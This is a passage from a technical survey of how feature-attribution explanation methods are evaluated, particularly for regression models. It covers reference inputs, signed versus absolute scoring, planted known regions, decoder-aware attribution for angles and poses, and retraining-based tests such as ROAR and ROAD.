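| Input × gradient | 14.7 | 1.8 | 21.6 | 6.0 |
| Gradient | 1.7 | −5.6 | 4.8 | −4.0 |
| Random order | 3.8 | −3.8 | 4.2 | −4.3 |

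KernelSHAP ranked first every time, but the order below it changed. LIME was close to the leaders on random pairs but far behind them when the reference was the average. Input × gradient did better with the average as the reference, where it matched Integrated Gradients. This is probably because Hama and colleagues had standardised the features, which made the average zero, and zero is also the reference implied by multiplying a gradient by a feature's value.

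The last row shows the effect of interactions. Random orders scored about +4 in one test and −4 in the other, which nearly cancel, as the theory predicts. The other rows should be compared with these scores. For example, the gradient's raising score of 1.7 on random pairs is worse than the 3.8 for a random order.

Raising scores were also much higher than lowering scores for every method. Hama and colleagues attribute this to the output being a mass, which cannot be negative. The network never predicted a negative mass, so most predictions have more room to rise than to fall. Any quantity with a lower limit, such as a price or a river's discharge, could produce the same imbalance even if neither order is better.

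With similar pairs, KernelSHAP's raising and lowering scores had a correlation of 0.82, so the two tests mostly agreed about which inputs it explained well. With random pairs, the correlation was −0.28. One random pair had a raising score above 150 GeV, about five times KernelSHAP's average, because the network gave an extreme output for a mixture of two very different collisions.

The reference matters as much in image classification. Hama and colleagues ran the deletion and insertion tests on one photo of an albatross with the same map, changing only the reference. The deletion area, where lower is better, was 0.270 with black and 0.981 with blur. The insertion area, where higher is better, was 0.201 with black and 0.740 with blur. The map therefore appears good at deletion and poor at insertion when the reference is black, and the opposite when it is blur.

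They also describe a case in which two references lead to opposite conclusions that are both correct. Someone alters a few pixels of a photo so that a classifier gives a different answer. Only those few pixels matter when the altered photo is the reference, but many matter when the reference is a blurred photo. The first result explains why the classifier's answer for the original photo differs from its answer for the altered one, and the second explains why it differs from its answer for the blurred one.

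Zero is a common default reference value, but often a poor one for numerical data. Hama and colleagues note that it would be a bad reference for blood sugar. Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2020) add, in *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, that if zero stands for "removed", a feature whose real value is zero always gets a score of zero. If a shop had no customers on Monday, that fact would get no attribution, however much it lowered the sales forecast.

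Ozyegen and colleagues replaced features with an average, taken over either the 30-day window being explained or the whole dataset. They rejected random noise because it adds peaks and slopes that a forecasting model may respond to. The choice of average determines what the original value is compared with. If the feature is a shop's customer count on Monday, the window average compares it with that shop's usual count that month, while the dataset average compares it with the count at a typical shop.

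For a regression model, the best reference is usually the input that the user would name in asking the question. If a buyer asks why one house costs more than the one next door, the reference is the house next door. Sarpong and Commey count the reference among the choices that define an attribution and want researchers to report it alongside the map. Researchers should also report the reference used in the test, because a method that measures from one reference can score badly against another without having made a mistake.

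### Absolute scores and signed scores

Another way to handle effects in both directions is to ignore their sign. Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) do this for regression in *BEExAI*, a software library and benchmark for attribution methods on tabular data. They rank features by the absolute value of their attributions and record the absolute change in the output. They argue that positive and negative contributions both produce a regression model's prediction, so the largest should come first regardless of sign.

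Sithakoul and colleagues' evidence is a set of curves for a model trained on data about diamonds. When they removed features in order of absolute attribution, the largest effects came first and the curve then levelled off. They found ordering by signed attribution less satisfactory. That curve moved sharply as they removed the most positive features, stayed almost flat through the unimportant ones, and moved sharply again as they removed the most negative ones.

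A correct signed map should produce three phases. In the house photo, the lowering order makes the price fall from 11 to 7, stay at 7, then rise to 10. A signed order puts the important features at both ends, so this shape looks wrong only if you expect them all to come first.

Ordering features by absolute attribution shows which ones a prediction depends on most, which helps an engineer look for a feature that the model should not be using. A seller wants to know which features raise the predicted price and which lower it, and a signed order shows this. A map can be good at one and poor at the other, as SHAP was when Xie and Al-Moubayed tested strength and direction separately inside GPT-2.

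Sithakoul and colleagues remove features together and take the absolute value afterwards, so opposite effects can still cancel. In the house photo, a correct map ranks the pool first and the road second, but removing both changes the price by only 1. A map that wrongly ranks the house second gets a better score, because removing the pool and the house changes the price by 4.

Their version of μFidelity, the correlation between summed attributions and the effects of removal, can be affected even more. These are the values for all the pairs in the house photo, using the correct map:

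| Features removed | Sum of absolute attributions | Absolute change in price | Sum of signed attributions | Signed fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool and road | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pool and house | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Road and house | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 |

The correlation is −0.84 for the absolute columns and 1 for the signed ones, although the map is perfect.

This matters more in practice when sets often contain large opposing effects. On the diamond data, Shapley values had a correlation of 0.88 on a neural network even with absolute values, so cancellation cannot have been severe there. An evaluator who wants an absolute score can also avoid the problem by changing one feature at a time, although this misses interactions between features. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) takes this approach, checking that a change to the feature with the highest absolute attribution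 moves the prediction more than an equal change to the feature with the lowest.

With absolute scores, a random order also no longer scores zero. It gets a positive score because an absolute change is never negative, and the evaluator has to run random maps to find out how high that score is. Sithakoul and colleagues include random attributions in their plots for this reason.

The two benchmarks nevertheless agree on much. On the diamond data, where targets range from 0 to 1, removing the top 30% of features changed the neural network's output by 0.110 with Shapley values, 0.105 with Integrated Gradients and 0.077 with the plain gradient. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients also led when the test kept only the top 30%, and the gradient was again last. Hama and colleagues found similar results with signed orders and different reference inputs.

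Sithakoul and colleagues replace removed features with zero, partly because this tends to bring a neural network's prediction close to zero. Because they rescale the targets, a prediction of zero corresponds to the lowest target value in the data. The meaning of a zero feature also depends on scaling. Their library can spread a feature's values evenly between 0 and 1, so that removing the feature sets it to its minimum, or fit them to a bell curve, so that removing it sets it to its median, a typical value.

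Unscaled scores depend on the size of the model's output, and rescaling makes scores from different datasets look similar. *Sea-Net* (2026), a study of time-series classifiers, does not base its claims on a perturbation-curve score because models with larger raw outputs get larger scores regardless of how well they rank the time points. The ABC has the same problem, so a score of 18 GeV cannot be compared with one of 0.6 on house prices. Comparing each method with a random order on the same model is safer.

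Readers also have to check whether a published score is signed, because the same name can refer to signed and unsigned scores. *Sea-Net* uses AOPCR for the average fall in a class's raw score, in which rises and falls can cancel. *WinTSR* (2024) uses it for the mean absolute error between a model's original forecast and its forecast after the change, which counts rises and falls alike.

### Change in output and change in error

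The "error" in *WinTSR* is the distance from the model's own earlier forecast, so it measures how much the output changed. Other evaluations use the distance from the true value, which measures accuracy.

Suppose the house in the photo sold for 9. The model predicts 11, so its error is 2. Without the pool, it predicts 7, and its error is still 2. The pool changed the prediction by 4, but a score based on the change in error would be zero, as if the pool were irrelevant.

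A bachelor's thesis by Boers, *Explanation methods for regression tasks*, shows how badly deletion and insertion tests can go wrong on a regression model. Boers ran them on a model that predicts age from photos of people aged 20 to 50, and expected the error to rise as the most important pixels were removed. But the error, averaged over 500 photos, fell for all three attribution methods. It was low even when the whole image was black, which Boers found questionable.

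The result probably has more to do with how the model handles black images than with the maps. A model gives every black image the same answer, and an answer near 35 is never wrong by more than about 15 years when everyone is between 20 and 50. On real photos the model could do much worse, and it predicted an age of 96 for one 35-year-old. Suppose deleting the highlighted pixels had brought that prediction down to 40. The output would have moved by 56 years, so the model must have been relying on those pixels. But the error would have dropped from 61 years to 5, so the map would have scored badly on the error-based test.

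Scoring by error serves a different purpose, which is to find the features a model needs to be accurate. Hama and colleagues scored this way using remove and retrain, which replaces the supposedly important features throughout the training data, trains a new model and measures its error on test data. Since error doesn't depend on whether a prediction is too high or too low, they expected ordering features by the absolute value of their attributions to do better than ordering them by signed value.

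On both the housing and the collision data, the error rose almost linearly with the number of features removed, regardless of the order of removal. Neither KernelSHAP nor Integrated Gradients may have found the features that mattered for accuracy, or the new models may have recovered the missing information from the remaining features. The second explanation is plausible for the collision data, where only 8 of the 16 features are independent and the rest can be calculated from them. In that case, the result provides little evidence about how the original network made its predictions.

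Scores based on the change in output and scores based on predictive performance nearly coincide when a model is very accurate, because its original prediction is then almost the same as the true value. Sithakoul and colleagues tested a neural network that explained about 98% of the variation in the targets of the diamond data. Their one score based on predictive performance ranked Integrated Gradients and Shapley values first, as did most of their output-based scores. The two kinds of score differ when the model is wrong, and wrong predictions are often the ones people want explained. To find out what produced a wrong prediction, an evaluator should measure the change in the output.

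## Building known regions for regression models that have none

Regression data rarely come with annotated regions, so supporters of localisation metrics build tasks where they know the relevant region in advance. They can then score an attribution map against that region as they would against a human-drawn box.

The simplest way to create a known region is to add a shape to the input at a known location. The software in *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) adds a distinctive shape to part of a background signal and records where it is. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* pastes circles, squares and triangles onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Both methods are for classification and assume that a model trained on such data will use the added shape.

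Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) show in *AttributionLab* how that assumption can fail. They trained a network to distinguish two images, each with one object in the centre and a smaller one at the edge. The network classified both images correctly, and still did so when shown only the edge objects, but with only the central objects it did no better than guessing. A map that correctly highlighted the edge object alone would have scored lower for missing the central one. The example is extreme, with one training image per class, but larger datasets can also contain more evidence than a network needs.

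*XAI-Units* (2025) concludes that regions known from synthetic data are trustworthy only when the model is also handcrafted. This requirement is stricter than necessary, because altering the data or the network's connections can also provide a guarantee, though a more limited one.

### Making the planted feature indispensable

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine a cancer centre that prints a timestamp on its X-rays. A model could detect cancer from the timestamp, but it could also ignore the timestamp and use the tumour. To force a model to use a planted feature, they make the original evidence unreliable:

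1. Keep each image's label with probability r, and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original content can now expect to be right at most max(r, 1 − r) of the time. If r is 0.5, it can only guess.
2. Alter each image according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to every positive image.
3. Train a model and check that its accuracy on new images is above the limit from step 1.
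4. Measure the share of absolute attribution that falls in the altered region.

A model whose expected accuracy is above the limit must be using the planted feature. A model could beat the limit by luck on a small test set, but the probability of this falls quickly as the test set grows.

The known region has to include every place where an alteration could appear. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A model can recognise a negative image by its empty top edge, so a map that highlights that edge is correct. Zhou and colleagues also found that a model trained on an earlier dataset did not need the planted feature. The dataset paired dogs and birds with particular backgrounds, but the model was accurate with the animal alone and with the background alone.

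In one experiment, researchers trained 100 networks to distinguish similar bird species, using random labels and one of five image alterations, such as a watermark or blurring. About 70 of the networks were more than 95% accurate, so nearly all the attribution should have fallen in the altered region. SHAP did best, but put only 69% there on average when the region covered 40% of the image. The methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence, so an attribution map could mislead people about the reason for a negative prediction.

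Zhou and colleagues tested only binary classification, but the same argument works for regression. Suppose someone randomly shuffles the prices assigned to a set of house photos, then draws on each photo a bar whose length encodes its new price. Without the bar, a model can do no better than predict the average price for every house, which gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the prices. A model with a much smaller error must be using the bar. This would give a regression task a known region, although it wouldn't determine how much attribution each pixel of the bar should get.

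### Cutting the connections

In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) guarantee that some parts of the input are irrelevant. They start from the grid pointing game, which arranges four photos of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid and measures the share of a map's positive attribution that falls on the photo of the class being explained. A uniform map scores 25%. The test needs no bounding boxes, but the other photos can still influence the output. In one grid with two breeds of dog, one dog's features affected the score for the other breed, so attribution on the "wrong" dog may have been correct.

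To rule this out, they pass each photo through the convolutional layers separately and give each its own final classifier. This is equivalent to zeroing every weight that would connect a class score to another photo, so no pixel in the other three photos can affect that score, whatever the network has learned. Blacking out the other photos would not guarantee this, because the shape and position of a black patch can affect the network's output. The same construction would work for a network that outputs a number, since it depends only on the connections.

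Rao and colleagues exposed a fault in Grad-CAM by putting two photos of the same class in opposite corners, with only one connected to the score being explained. Grad-CAM highlighted both because it averages gradients over the whole feature map, which discards their locations.

However, the guarantee covers only the disconnected photos. Rao, Böhle and Schiele acknowledge in an earlier version of the work, *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, that they cannot judge attributions inside the connected photo. A map that highlighted an irrelevant patch of sky there would get a perfect score.

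### Setting the weights by hand

Zhang and colleagues design the data and set every weight in the network themselves. In one task, the network counts the white pixels in a black-and-white image and outputs the remainder after dividing the count by 30. For an image with 100 white pixels, the output is 10.

Convolutional layers first add up the white pixels. The next layer subtracts 0, 30, 60 and so on from the total and replaces negative results with zero. For a total of 100, this gives 100, 70, 40, 10 and 0. The differences between neighbouring values are 30, 30, 30 and 10, and the network removes every 30, leaving 10. The network has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, which makes it comparable in size to a small trained network.

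This calculation is simple enough for anyone to see that only the white pixels matter. Zhang and colleagues give every white pixel the same importance, which is right for the count but not quite for the output. Removing one of 100 white pixels lowers the output from 10 to 9, but removing one of 90 raises it from 0 to 29. The design therefore provides a known region but no single set of correct signed scores.

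An ordinary deletion test fails on this task, because removing 30 white pixels leaves the output at 10. Zhang and colleagues instead removed one pixel at a time and counted the steps at which the output changed. This test's ranking of 11 maps had a correlation of 0.98 with their ranking by overlap with the white pixels. This is weak evidence for deletion tests in general, because the number of steps that change the output is the number of white pixels removed.

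Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepSHAP (a fast approximation to Shapley values for neural networks) were almost perfect on the counting task but less reliable on a classification task in which a hand-built network picks the most common colour. Integrated Gradients passed when its reference was the true background, a very dark grey, but failed when the reference was black, which looks almost the same. DeepSHAP found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.

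Zhang and colleagues argue that if a method fails on such a network, it cannot be trusted to work on every network of that kind. Even a method that passes may still fail on some other network.

### When the last step discards part of the output

In *Attribution Through the Decoder*, Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026) study models that predict angles, gaze directions and rotations. These models usually end with a fixed step, called a decoder, that turns the raw output into the prediction.

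A network that predicts the time of day can represent it as an angle on a 24-hour clock face and output two coordinates, the angle's sine and cosine. The decoder then computes the time from the direction of the vector they form. The outputs (0.6, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.6) point the same way, so they give the same time even though the second vector is twice as long. Gaze models do the same with three coordinates, and models that predict rotations often use four or six.

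Attribution methods are usually applied to the raw coordinates, so they can give credit to a pixel that changes only the vector's length. Suppose the sine coordinate s is 0 and the cosine coordinate c is 1, which means midnight. One pixel raises s, and another raises c at the same rate. Only the first turns the vector and changes the predicted time. Bin Zaqy and Bent compare two ways of weighting the gradients g_s and g_c of the two coordinates:

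raw weight = √(g_s² + g_c²)

corrected weight = c · g_s − s · g_c

If the first pixel has gradients of 1 and 0, its raw and corrected weights are both 1. If the second pixel has gradients of 0 and 1, its raw weight is 1 but its corrected weight is 0. The corrected weight is proportional to the gradient of the predicted angle.

They then built a task in which half of each image affects only the vector's length. In the version with clock-like angles, the position of stripes in the left half encodes the angle, and the contrast of stripes in the right half sets the length. One branch of the network receives only the left half and outputs a direction. The other receives only the right half and outputs a positive number, and the network multiplies the direction by that number. Multiplying a vector by a positive number changes its length but not its direction, so the right half cannot change the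 predicted angle, whatever weights the network learns.

The table shows the share of absolute attribution that fell on the irrelevant half. An even spread would put 50% there.

| Map | Angle | Direction in space | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three gradient methods, raw weight | 48–57% | 49–72% | 24–25% |
| LIME, adapted to directions | 5% | 18% | 11% |
| The same gradient methods, corrected weight | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
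| The same gradient methods, effect on length only | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The 72% figure is for Grad-CAM on directions in space, which Bin Zaqy and Bent tested on only 30 images. The last row confirms that the misplaced attribution comes from the vector's length.

Correcting Integrated Gradients scores at the end isn't enough. Bin Zaqy and Bent give the example of a model with inputs a and b and output e^b · (sin a, cos a), where b affects only the output's length, not its angle. With the reference (0, 0) and the input (π/2, 1), applying Integrated Gradients to the raw coordinates and correcting the scores at the end gives b a score of about −2.56. Applying it directly to the angle gives b the correct score of 0.

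### Gaze, pose and time of day

The real photos had no known region, so Bin Zaqy and Bent used deletion, blacking out the highest-ranked pixels and measuring how much the prediction changed.

These tests mostly concern a different fault. The gaze networks fix their output's length at 1, so no pixel can get credit for changing it. But Grad-CAM is usually applied to such a network by explaining the sum of its coordinates, which can miss real changes in direction. On the clock, turning the vector by 1° from midnight changes the sum of its sine and cosine by about 0.017. The same turn from 3:00, where the angle is 45°, changes it by only 0.0002. Bin Zaqy and Bent prove that, among vectors of a given length, any smooth single score has at least two directions from which a small turn barely changes it. For gaze and rotation, their own maps combine the effects in every direction the prediction can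 move.

In the gaze test, they trained five networks and explained their predictions for photos of one person. Deleting the top 10% of pixels moved the predicted gaze by 6.50° with the corrected Grad-CAM and 4.52° with the usual one, a gain of 44%. The gain disappeared by 70% deletion, and after that the corrected version did slightly worse. Occlusion did better than the corrected Grad-CAM at every deletion level on the one network where they compared the two. It had an advantage because it covers patches with black, as the test does, but it needed 169 runs of the network per image.

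The pose test used photos of objects such as vehicles and furniture, and a network that outputs six numbers, which are decoded into a rotation matrix. Averaged over nine levels of deletion, the predicted rotation moved by 63.0° with the corrected map and 48.9° with a map of the summed coordinates, a gain of 14.1°. A third map explained the sum of the entries in the decoded matrix, which excluded everything the decoder discards, but the prediction moved by only 49.2°. Nearly all the corrected map's gain must therefore have come from following every direction of change.

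The results were mixed for four networks that predicted the time of day from photos of plants. The corrected Grad-CAM moved the prediction further than the usual one on two networks and less far on the other two. With Integrated Gradients, the predicted time shifted by 6 to 8 hours, and explaining the angle instead of a raw score changed that shift by at most 0.04 hours.

### Checking the direction on a clock

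Deletion displacement is unsigned, so it doesn't show whether the map was right about which pixels made the predicted time later. Bin Zaqy and Bent test this with directional consistency. They take the 100 pixels with the highest positive attribution in each photo and black them out one at a time. A positive score means that the pixel pushed the prediction later, so removing it should make the prediction earlier:

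directional consistency = share of deletions for which φᵢ · Δᵢ < 0,

where φᵢ is the pixel's attribution and Δᵢ is the change in the predicted time. Random signs would score about 50%, and a deletion that changes nothing counts as a failure.

The calculation of the change has to account for wrap-around. A prediction that moves from 23:50 to 00:10 is 20 minutes later, but subtracting the first time from the second gives −23 hours and 40 minutes, which has the wrong size and sign. A pixel with a positive score would then pass the test even though removing it made the prediction later. Bin Zaqy and Bent therefore add or subtract 24 hours where necessary so that every change lies between −12 and +12 hours. For rotations and directions in space, they measure the smallest angle between the two predictions.

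Wrap-around can also affect the maps. In the linear model that LIME fits, a small step across midnight can appear as a huge effect. Fitting the sine and cosine instead increased the deletion displacement on all four networks, by 0.14 to 0.76 hours, but allowing for wrap-around made almost no difference for occlusion.

The table gives the average displacement after deletion, followed by directional consistency where the map has signs.

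| Map | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | EfficientNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual Grad-CAM | 2.10 h | 0.94 h | 0.65 h | 1.10 h |
| Corrected Grad-CAM | 1.58 h, 66% | 1.32 h, 49% | 1.94 h, 45% | 0.73 h, 52% |
| Integrated Gradients on the angle | 6.16 h, 60% | 7.07 h, 53% | 6.36 h, 52% | 8.39 h, 74% |
| Signed occlusion | 4.74 h, 59% | 5.49 h, 55% | 4.97 h, 54% | 7.80 h, 56% |

On ResNet50, removing the pixels that Integrated Gradients highlighted moved the prediction by an average of seven hours, but the signs of its attributions were right only 53% of the time, which Bin Zaqy and Bent could not distinguish from chance. Results also varied between training runs, with the corrected Grad-CAM scoring 66% on one ResNet18 and 49% on a retrained one.

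The test may account for part of the weakness. One pixel hardly affects a prediction made from a whole photo, so many of the changes in prediction may be little more than noise. The ABC is less affected by this problem because it replaces features cumulatively. Directional consistency also checks only positive scores, so a map could get all its negative scores wrong without penalty.

### Does success on a built task carry over?

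The tests by Rao and colleagues give one reason for doubt. Gradient methods were nearly perfect when the other photos were disconnected. But on ordinary grids, when most of these methods explained the whole network, positive attribution was almost as likely to fall outside the correct photo as inside it. The disconnected version is easy because the gradient is exactly zero wherever there is no connection. In an ordinary network, almost every pixel has some small influence, and the method has to pick out the important ones. Blurring the Integrated Gradients maps greatly improved their scores on ordinary grids, so noise had been hiding some of the right information.

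The 72% error depended on a network with two separate branches. When Bin Zaqy and Bent trained a single network on the whole image, the raw, corrected and length-only versions of Grad-CAM put almost the same share of attribution on the left half. That network was also deeper, so they ran a more controlled test with 35 two-branch networks. They fed the length branch a growing proportion of information from the left half, while the angle branch still received nothing from the right half. As the proportion rose from 0 to 0.9, the corrected map's advantage in the share of attribution on the relevant half fell from 63 to 40 percentage points.

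Real networks usually share features between their outputs, so 72% is probably closer to a worst case than a typical figure. But the raw maps still credited length, even though the gap was smaller. The length now depended partly on the left half, so some of the credit for it fell in the right place for the wrong reason, which a localisation metric cannot detect.

Deletion on real photos can reverse the ranking. Bin Zaqy and Bent applied Grad-CAM to six different scores from one time-of-day network, using 100 photos. Deleting the pixels highlighted by the two versions that ignore length moved the prediction least, by about 1.6 hours, while deleting those highlighted for the cosine coordinate alone moved it by 2.9 hours. A map of the cosine may find pixels that also matter for the angle, and a gradient describes tiny changes better than large deletions. Nobody knows which pixels are relevant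 in these photos, so the result doesn't show whether the maps or the deletion test is at fault.

A method's failures carry over to other networks better than its successes, particularly when the method's design causes them. Grad-CAM loses information about position because it averages gradients, and this will happen on any network where it averages them the same way. Rao and colleagues found similar trends across seven image networks. Zhang and colleagues saw DeepSHAP assign a mix of positive and negative scores to neighbouring pixels of similar colour in a trained image network too, although they could not check which signs were correct.

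Some evidence also suggests that the blind spots matter on real photos. In the built rotation task, a map of the summed coordinates put about 96% of its attribution on the relevant half when the prediction was far from a blind spot, but only about 50% when it was close. On the pose photos, the corrected map's advantage was also larger near the blind spots in all five networks. Poses near the blind spots were also harder to predict, which may explain some of the difference.

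Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining the real model, developers train one that is guaranteed to use a known feature and check whether the attribution method finds it. For house prices, they could train the same kind of network as the real model on the shuffled photos with bars. That would bring the built task closer to the real one, but a bar is compact and easy to see. If the real evidence is spread over the whole photo, a planted change in brightness or colour would be a closer match.

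## Whether an altered input is a fair test

The main objection to intervention-based metrics is that when an edit changes a model's output, the cause may be either the content that was removed or a replacement unlike the training data. For example, an image classifier's output may change when a black square covers part of a photo because classifiers are not usually trained on such images.

A photo of a freight car in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) shows how large the second effect can be. A classifier gave "freight car" a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered it to 0.391. Greying out the background in irregular segments lowered it to 0.003, although the car was still in plain view. Judged by these drops alone, the background matters more than the car, but a deletion test may partly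 measure how quickly greying makes a photo look like something unrelated. Agarwal and Nguyen checked the top labels for 100,000 such greyed copies of 200 photos, and about a fifth fell into just three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze, and a mushroom called hen-of-the-wood.

The problem is harder to notice in regression because a price model just returns a price, with no label like "jigsaw" to reveal it. The output may also be unbounded, whereas a probability cannot fall below zero. In Hama and colleagues' network, one input that mixed two very different collisions produced an extreme prediction.

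### Removing too little or disturbing too much

A replacement can also preserve too much of the original image. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire photos, the average probability of the original class was still 0.32. They also cut the birds out of 1,000 photos and filled the holes. A classifier recognised 92.3% of the original photos, 26.4% when the holes were filled with blur, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with background painted in by a generative model, and 4.4% with random noise. Noise may have scored lowest because it hides the bird best or because it disrupts the classifier's response to the rest of the photo, and accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

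In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) measured separately how much information a replacement removes and how strange it makes the image. They used the fall in the strength of the class scores to estimate how much information was removed. They measured strangeness as the distance, in the model's representation, between the altered image and the nearest ordinary image. No replacement they tested did well on both measures, and those that removed more information tended to produce stranger images.

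Their deletion ranking of more than 15 attribution methods changed greatly depending on what replaced the removed features. Switching between blur and the channel mean had similarly reversed some methods' advantage on Kuturin and colleagues' earlier detector. Picard and colleagues prove that the ranking can change in this way even with a linear model. If zero replaces a removed feature, occlusion, Integrated Gradients, RISE and input × gradient all give the best possible order. If the test adds random noise to the feature instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad give the best order.

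In the small regression model f = 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 5, setting a to zero changes the output by 3 and setting b to zero changes it by 5, so b should rank first. Adding noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the output by 1.5 on average for a and 0.5 for b, so a should rank first. Setting an input to zero measures the effect of its difference from zero, while adding noise measures sensitivity to a small change. Picard and colleagues call the disagreement a contradiction, but it is better described as a difference in what is measured. It would arise even if every altered input were perfectly realistic, so making edits more natural can't remove the need to choose a reference.

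Insertion rankings were much more stable than deletion rankings across 11 replacements, but Picard and colleagues don't find this reassuring. About 80% of the insertion score accumulated while the image was still far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score accumulated while the image was fairly normal. An insertion test begins with an entirely blank or blurred image, so maps that quickly make it look like a photo again score higher.

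*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) tested two trivial controls, a random map and a blob at the image centre, on 1,000 photos with a standard classifier. On insertion, where higher is better, the blob scored 0.576 and the random map 0.352, partly because objects in these photos are often central. On deletion, where lower is better, the random map scored 0.152, beating both the blob (0.194) and the attribution method occlusion (0.192). This is probably because removing scattered pixels damages the whole image at once, while removing a compact area leaves the rest intact. A fair random control should therefore remove pieces of the same size and shape as the map being tested does.

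To avoid relying on altered inputs alone, Danese and colleagues report localisation alongside deletion and insertion. But overlap with an annotated box can't show whether an edit changed the output because the edited input was unusual. Repeating the deletion and insertion tests with several replacements for the edited region checks this more directly.

### The shape of the hole

When an evaluator removes pixels from an image, the mask, meaning the pattern of removed pixels, can leak the answer. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give the example of a classifier that has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map highlights the object, and the evaluator blacks it out, but the position of the black patch still shows which side the object was on.

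The leak matters most when the evaluator trains a new model on the altered images, because the new model can learn from the shapes of the removed regions. If a map outlines every swimming pool in a set of house photos and the evaluator removes those pools, a retrained price model can learn that a pool-shaped hole adds $40,000 to a house's price. The model's accuracy then falls very little, and the map gets a poor score because its outlines were accurate enough to reveal the pools.

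Rong and colleagues separate the leak from the evidence that the test is meant to measure. Let C be the correct label, M the mask and x′ the altered image. I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side is everything a new model could learn about the label from the altered image. The first term on the right is what the image adds for someone who already knows the mask, which is what the test should measure. I(M; C) is the information about the label in the mask's shape. The last term is what the mask would still add for someone who has seen the altered image. If every removed pixel has the same conspicuous colour, the mask is visible in the image, so the last term is zero and does not offset the label information leaked by the mask's shape.

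They then trained a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values, for a dataset of small photos in ten classes. With masks from one variant of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photos. High accuracy after removal is therefore poor evidence that a map missed the important pixels.

### Retraining after removal

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed remove and retrain (ROAR), the test that Hama and colleagues applied to regression, to address the problem that altered inputs differ from the data a model was trained on. For an image classifier, the evaluator removes the highest-scoring pixels and retrains the model on the altered images, so that images with holes are no longer unusual. The further the retrained model's accuracy falls, the better the map is judged to be.

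Many popular attribution methods did no better than random removal on this test. The leak through the mask is one possible reason. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* identifies another, which it calls the sign issue. In the earlier example of dogs and wolves, a feature raised the raw score of "wolf" more than that of "dog", so it had a negative attribution in photos of dogs and would have a positive one in photos of wolves. ROAR removes the features with the highest attributions first, so it takes this feature out of the wolf photos and leaves it in the dog photos, where its presence almost perfectly indicates a dog. A new model trained on these photos does well, and ROAR counts this against the map even though the map scored the feature correctly.

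Regression has a simpler version of the same fault. Removing the pixels with the highest signed scores from house photos takes out the pools, which raise the prediction, but leaves the roads, which lower it, and a retrained model can still use the roads. Ranking pixels by absolute value fixes this, but the retrained model can still find evidence that the original never used. ROAR can then penalise a map for leaving out something that was irrelevant to the original model.

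The paper's main proposal is to reverse the test by keeping the highest-scoring pixels, removing the rest and retraining. Higher accuracy then means a better map. A second version starts from the original model and updates only its last layer, using 10% of the data and 10% of the training passes. This is about 100 times faster than full retraining, and the resulting model stays closer to the one the maps were supposed to explain.

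With 90% of each image removed, ROAR ranked all three gradient-based methods below random on three small datasets. Among the three, it ranked Integrated Gradients highest on one dataset and lowest on another. The reversed test ranked Integrated Gradients first every time. The paper takes this as evidence that the new test works, because Integrated Gradients has stronger theoretical support. That reasoning is partly circular, and the test also set removed pixels to the same reference that Integrated Gradients used.

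The result for a large transformer is more persuasive because the method expected to score best did not. Here the score was the gap in accuracy between keeping the important pixels and removing them, summed over different amounts of removal. Integrated Gradients scored 21.5 on a convolutional network but only 3.3 on the transformer, where a version averaged over noisy inputs scored 30.1. The paper illustrates one possible explanation with the function f = (x₁ − x₂)². Between the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the two features rise together, so the output and both gradients stay at zero along the path. Integrated Gradients therefore gives both features a score of zero, although resetting either alone would change the output from 0 to 1.

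### Filling the hole from its surroundings

Rong and colleagues designed remove and debias (ROAD) to avoid retraining by making the removed pixels hard to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. If the direct neighbours all have a brightness of 120 and the diagonal ones 60, the removed pixel gets 4 × 120/6 + 4 × 60/12 = 100. When neighbouring pixels were removed too, ROAD solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a model cannot recognise the fill by its smoothness.

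One study ranked eight attribution methods twice, removing the most important pixels first and then the least important first, to see whether the rankings agreed. When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the two rankings were unrelated after retraining, with a correlation of −0.01. With the study's new fill, the correlation was 0.61. The new fill also made retraining matter much less. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least important were. Skipping retraining cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

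Agreement between tests doesn't prove that either is right, but such a large change from altering only the fill colour is strong evidence that the old rankings depended heavily on visible holes. The method relies on neighbouring values being similar, which is true of pixels and often of sensor readings a minute apart. It makes no sense for most tables, where the column next to floor area may be the year of construction.

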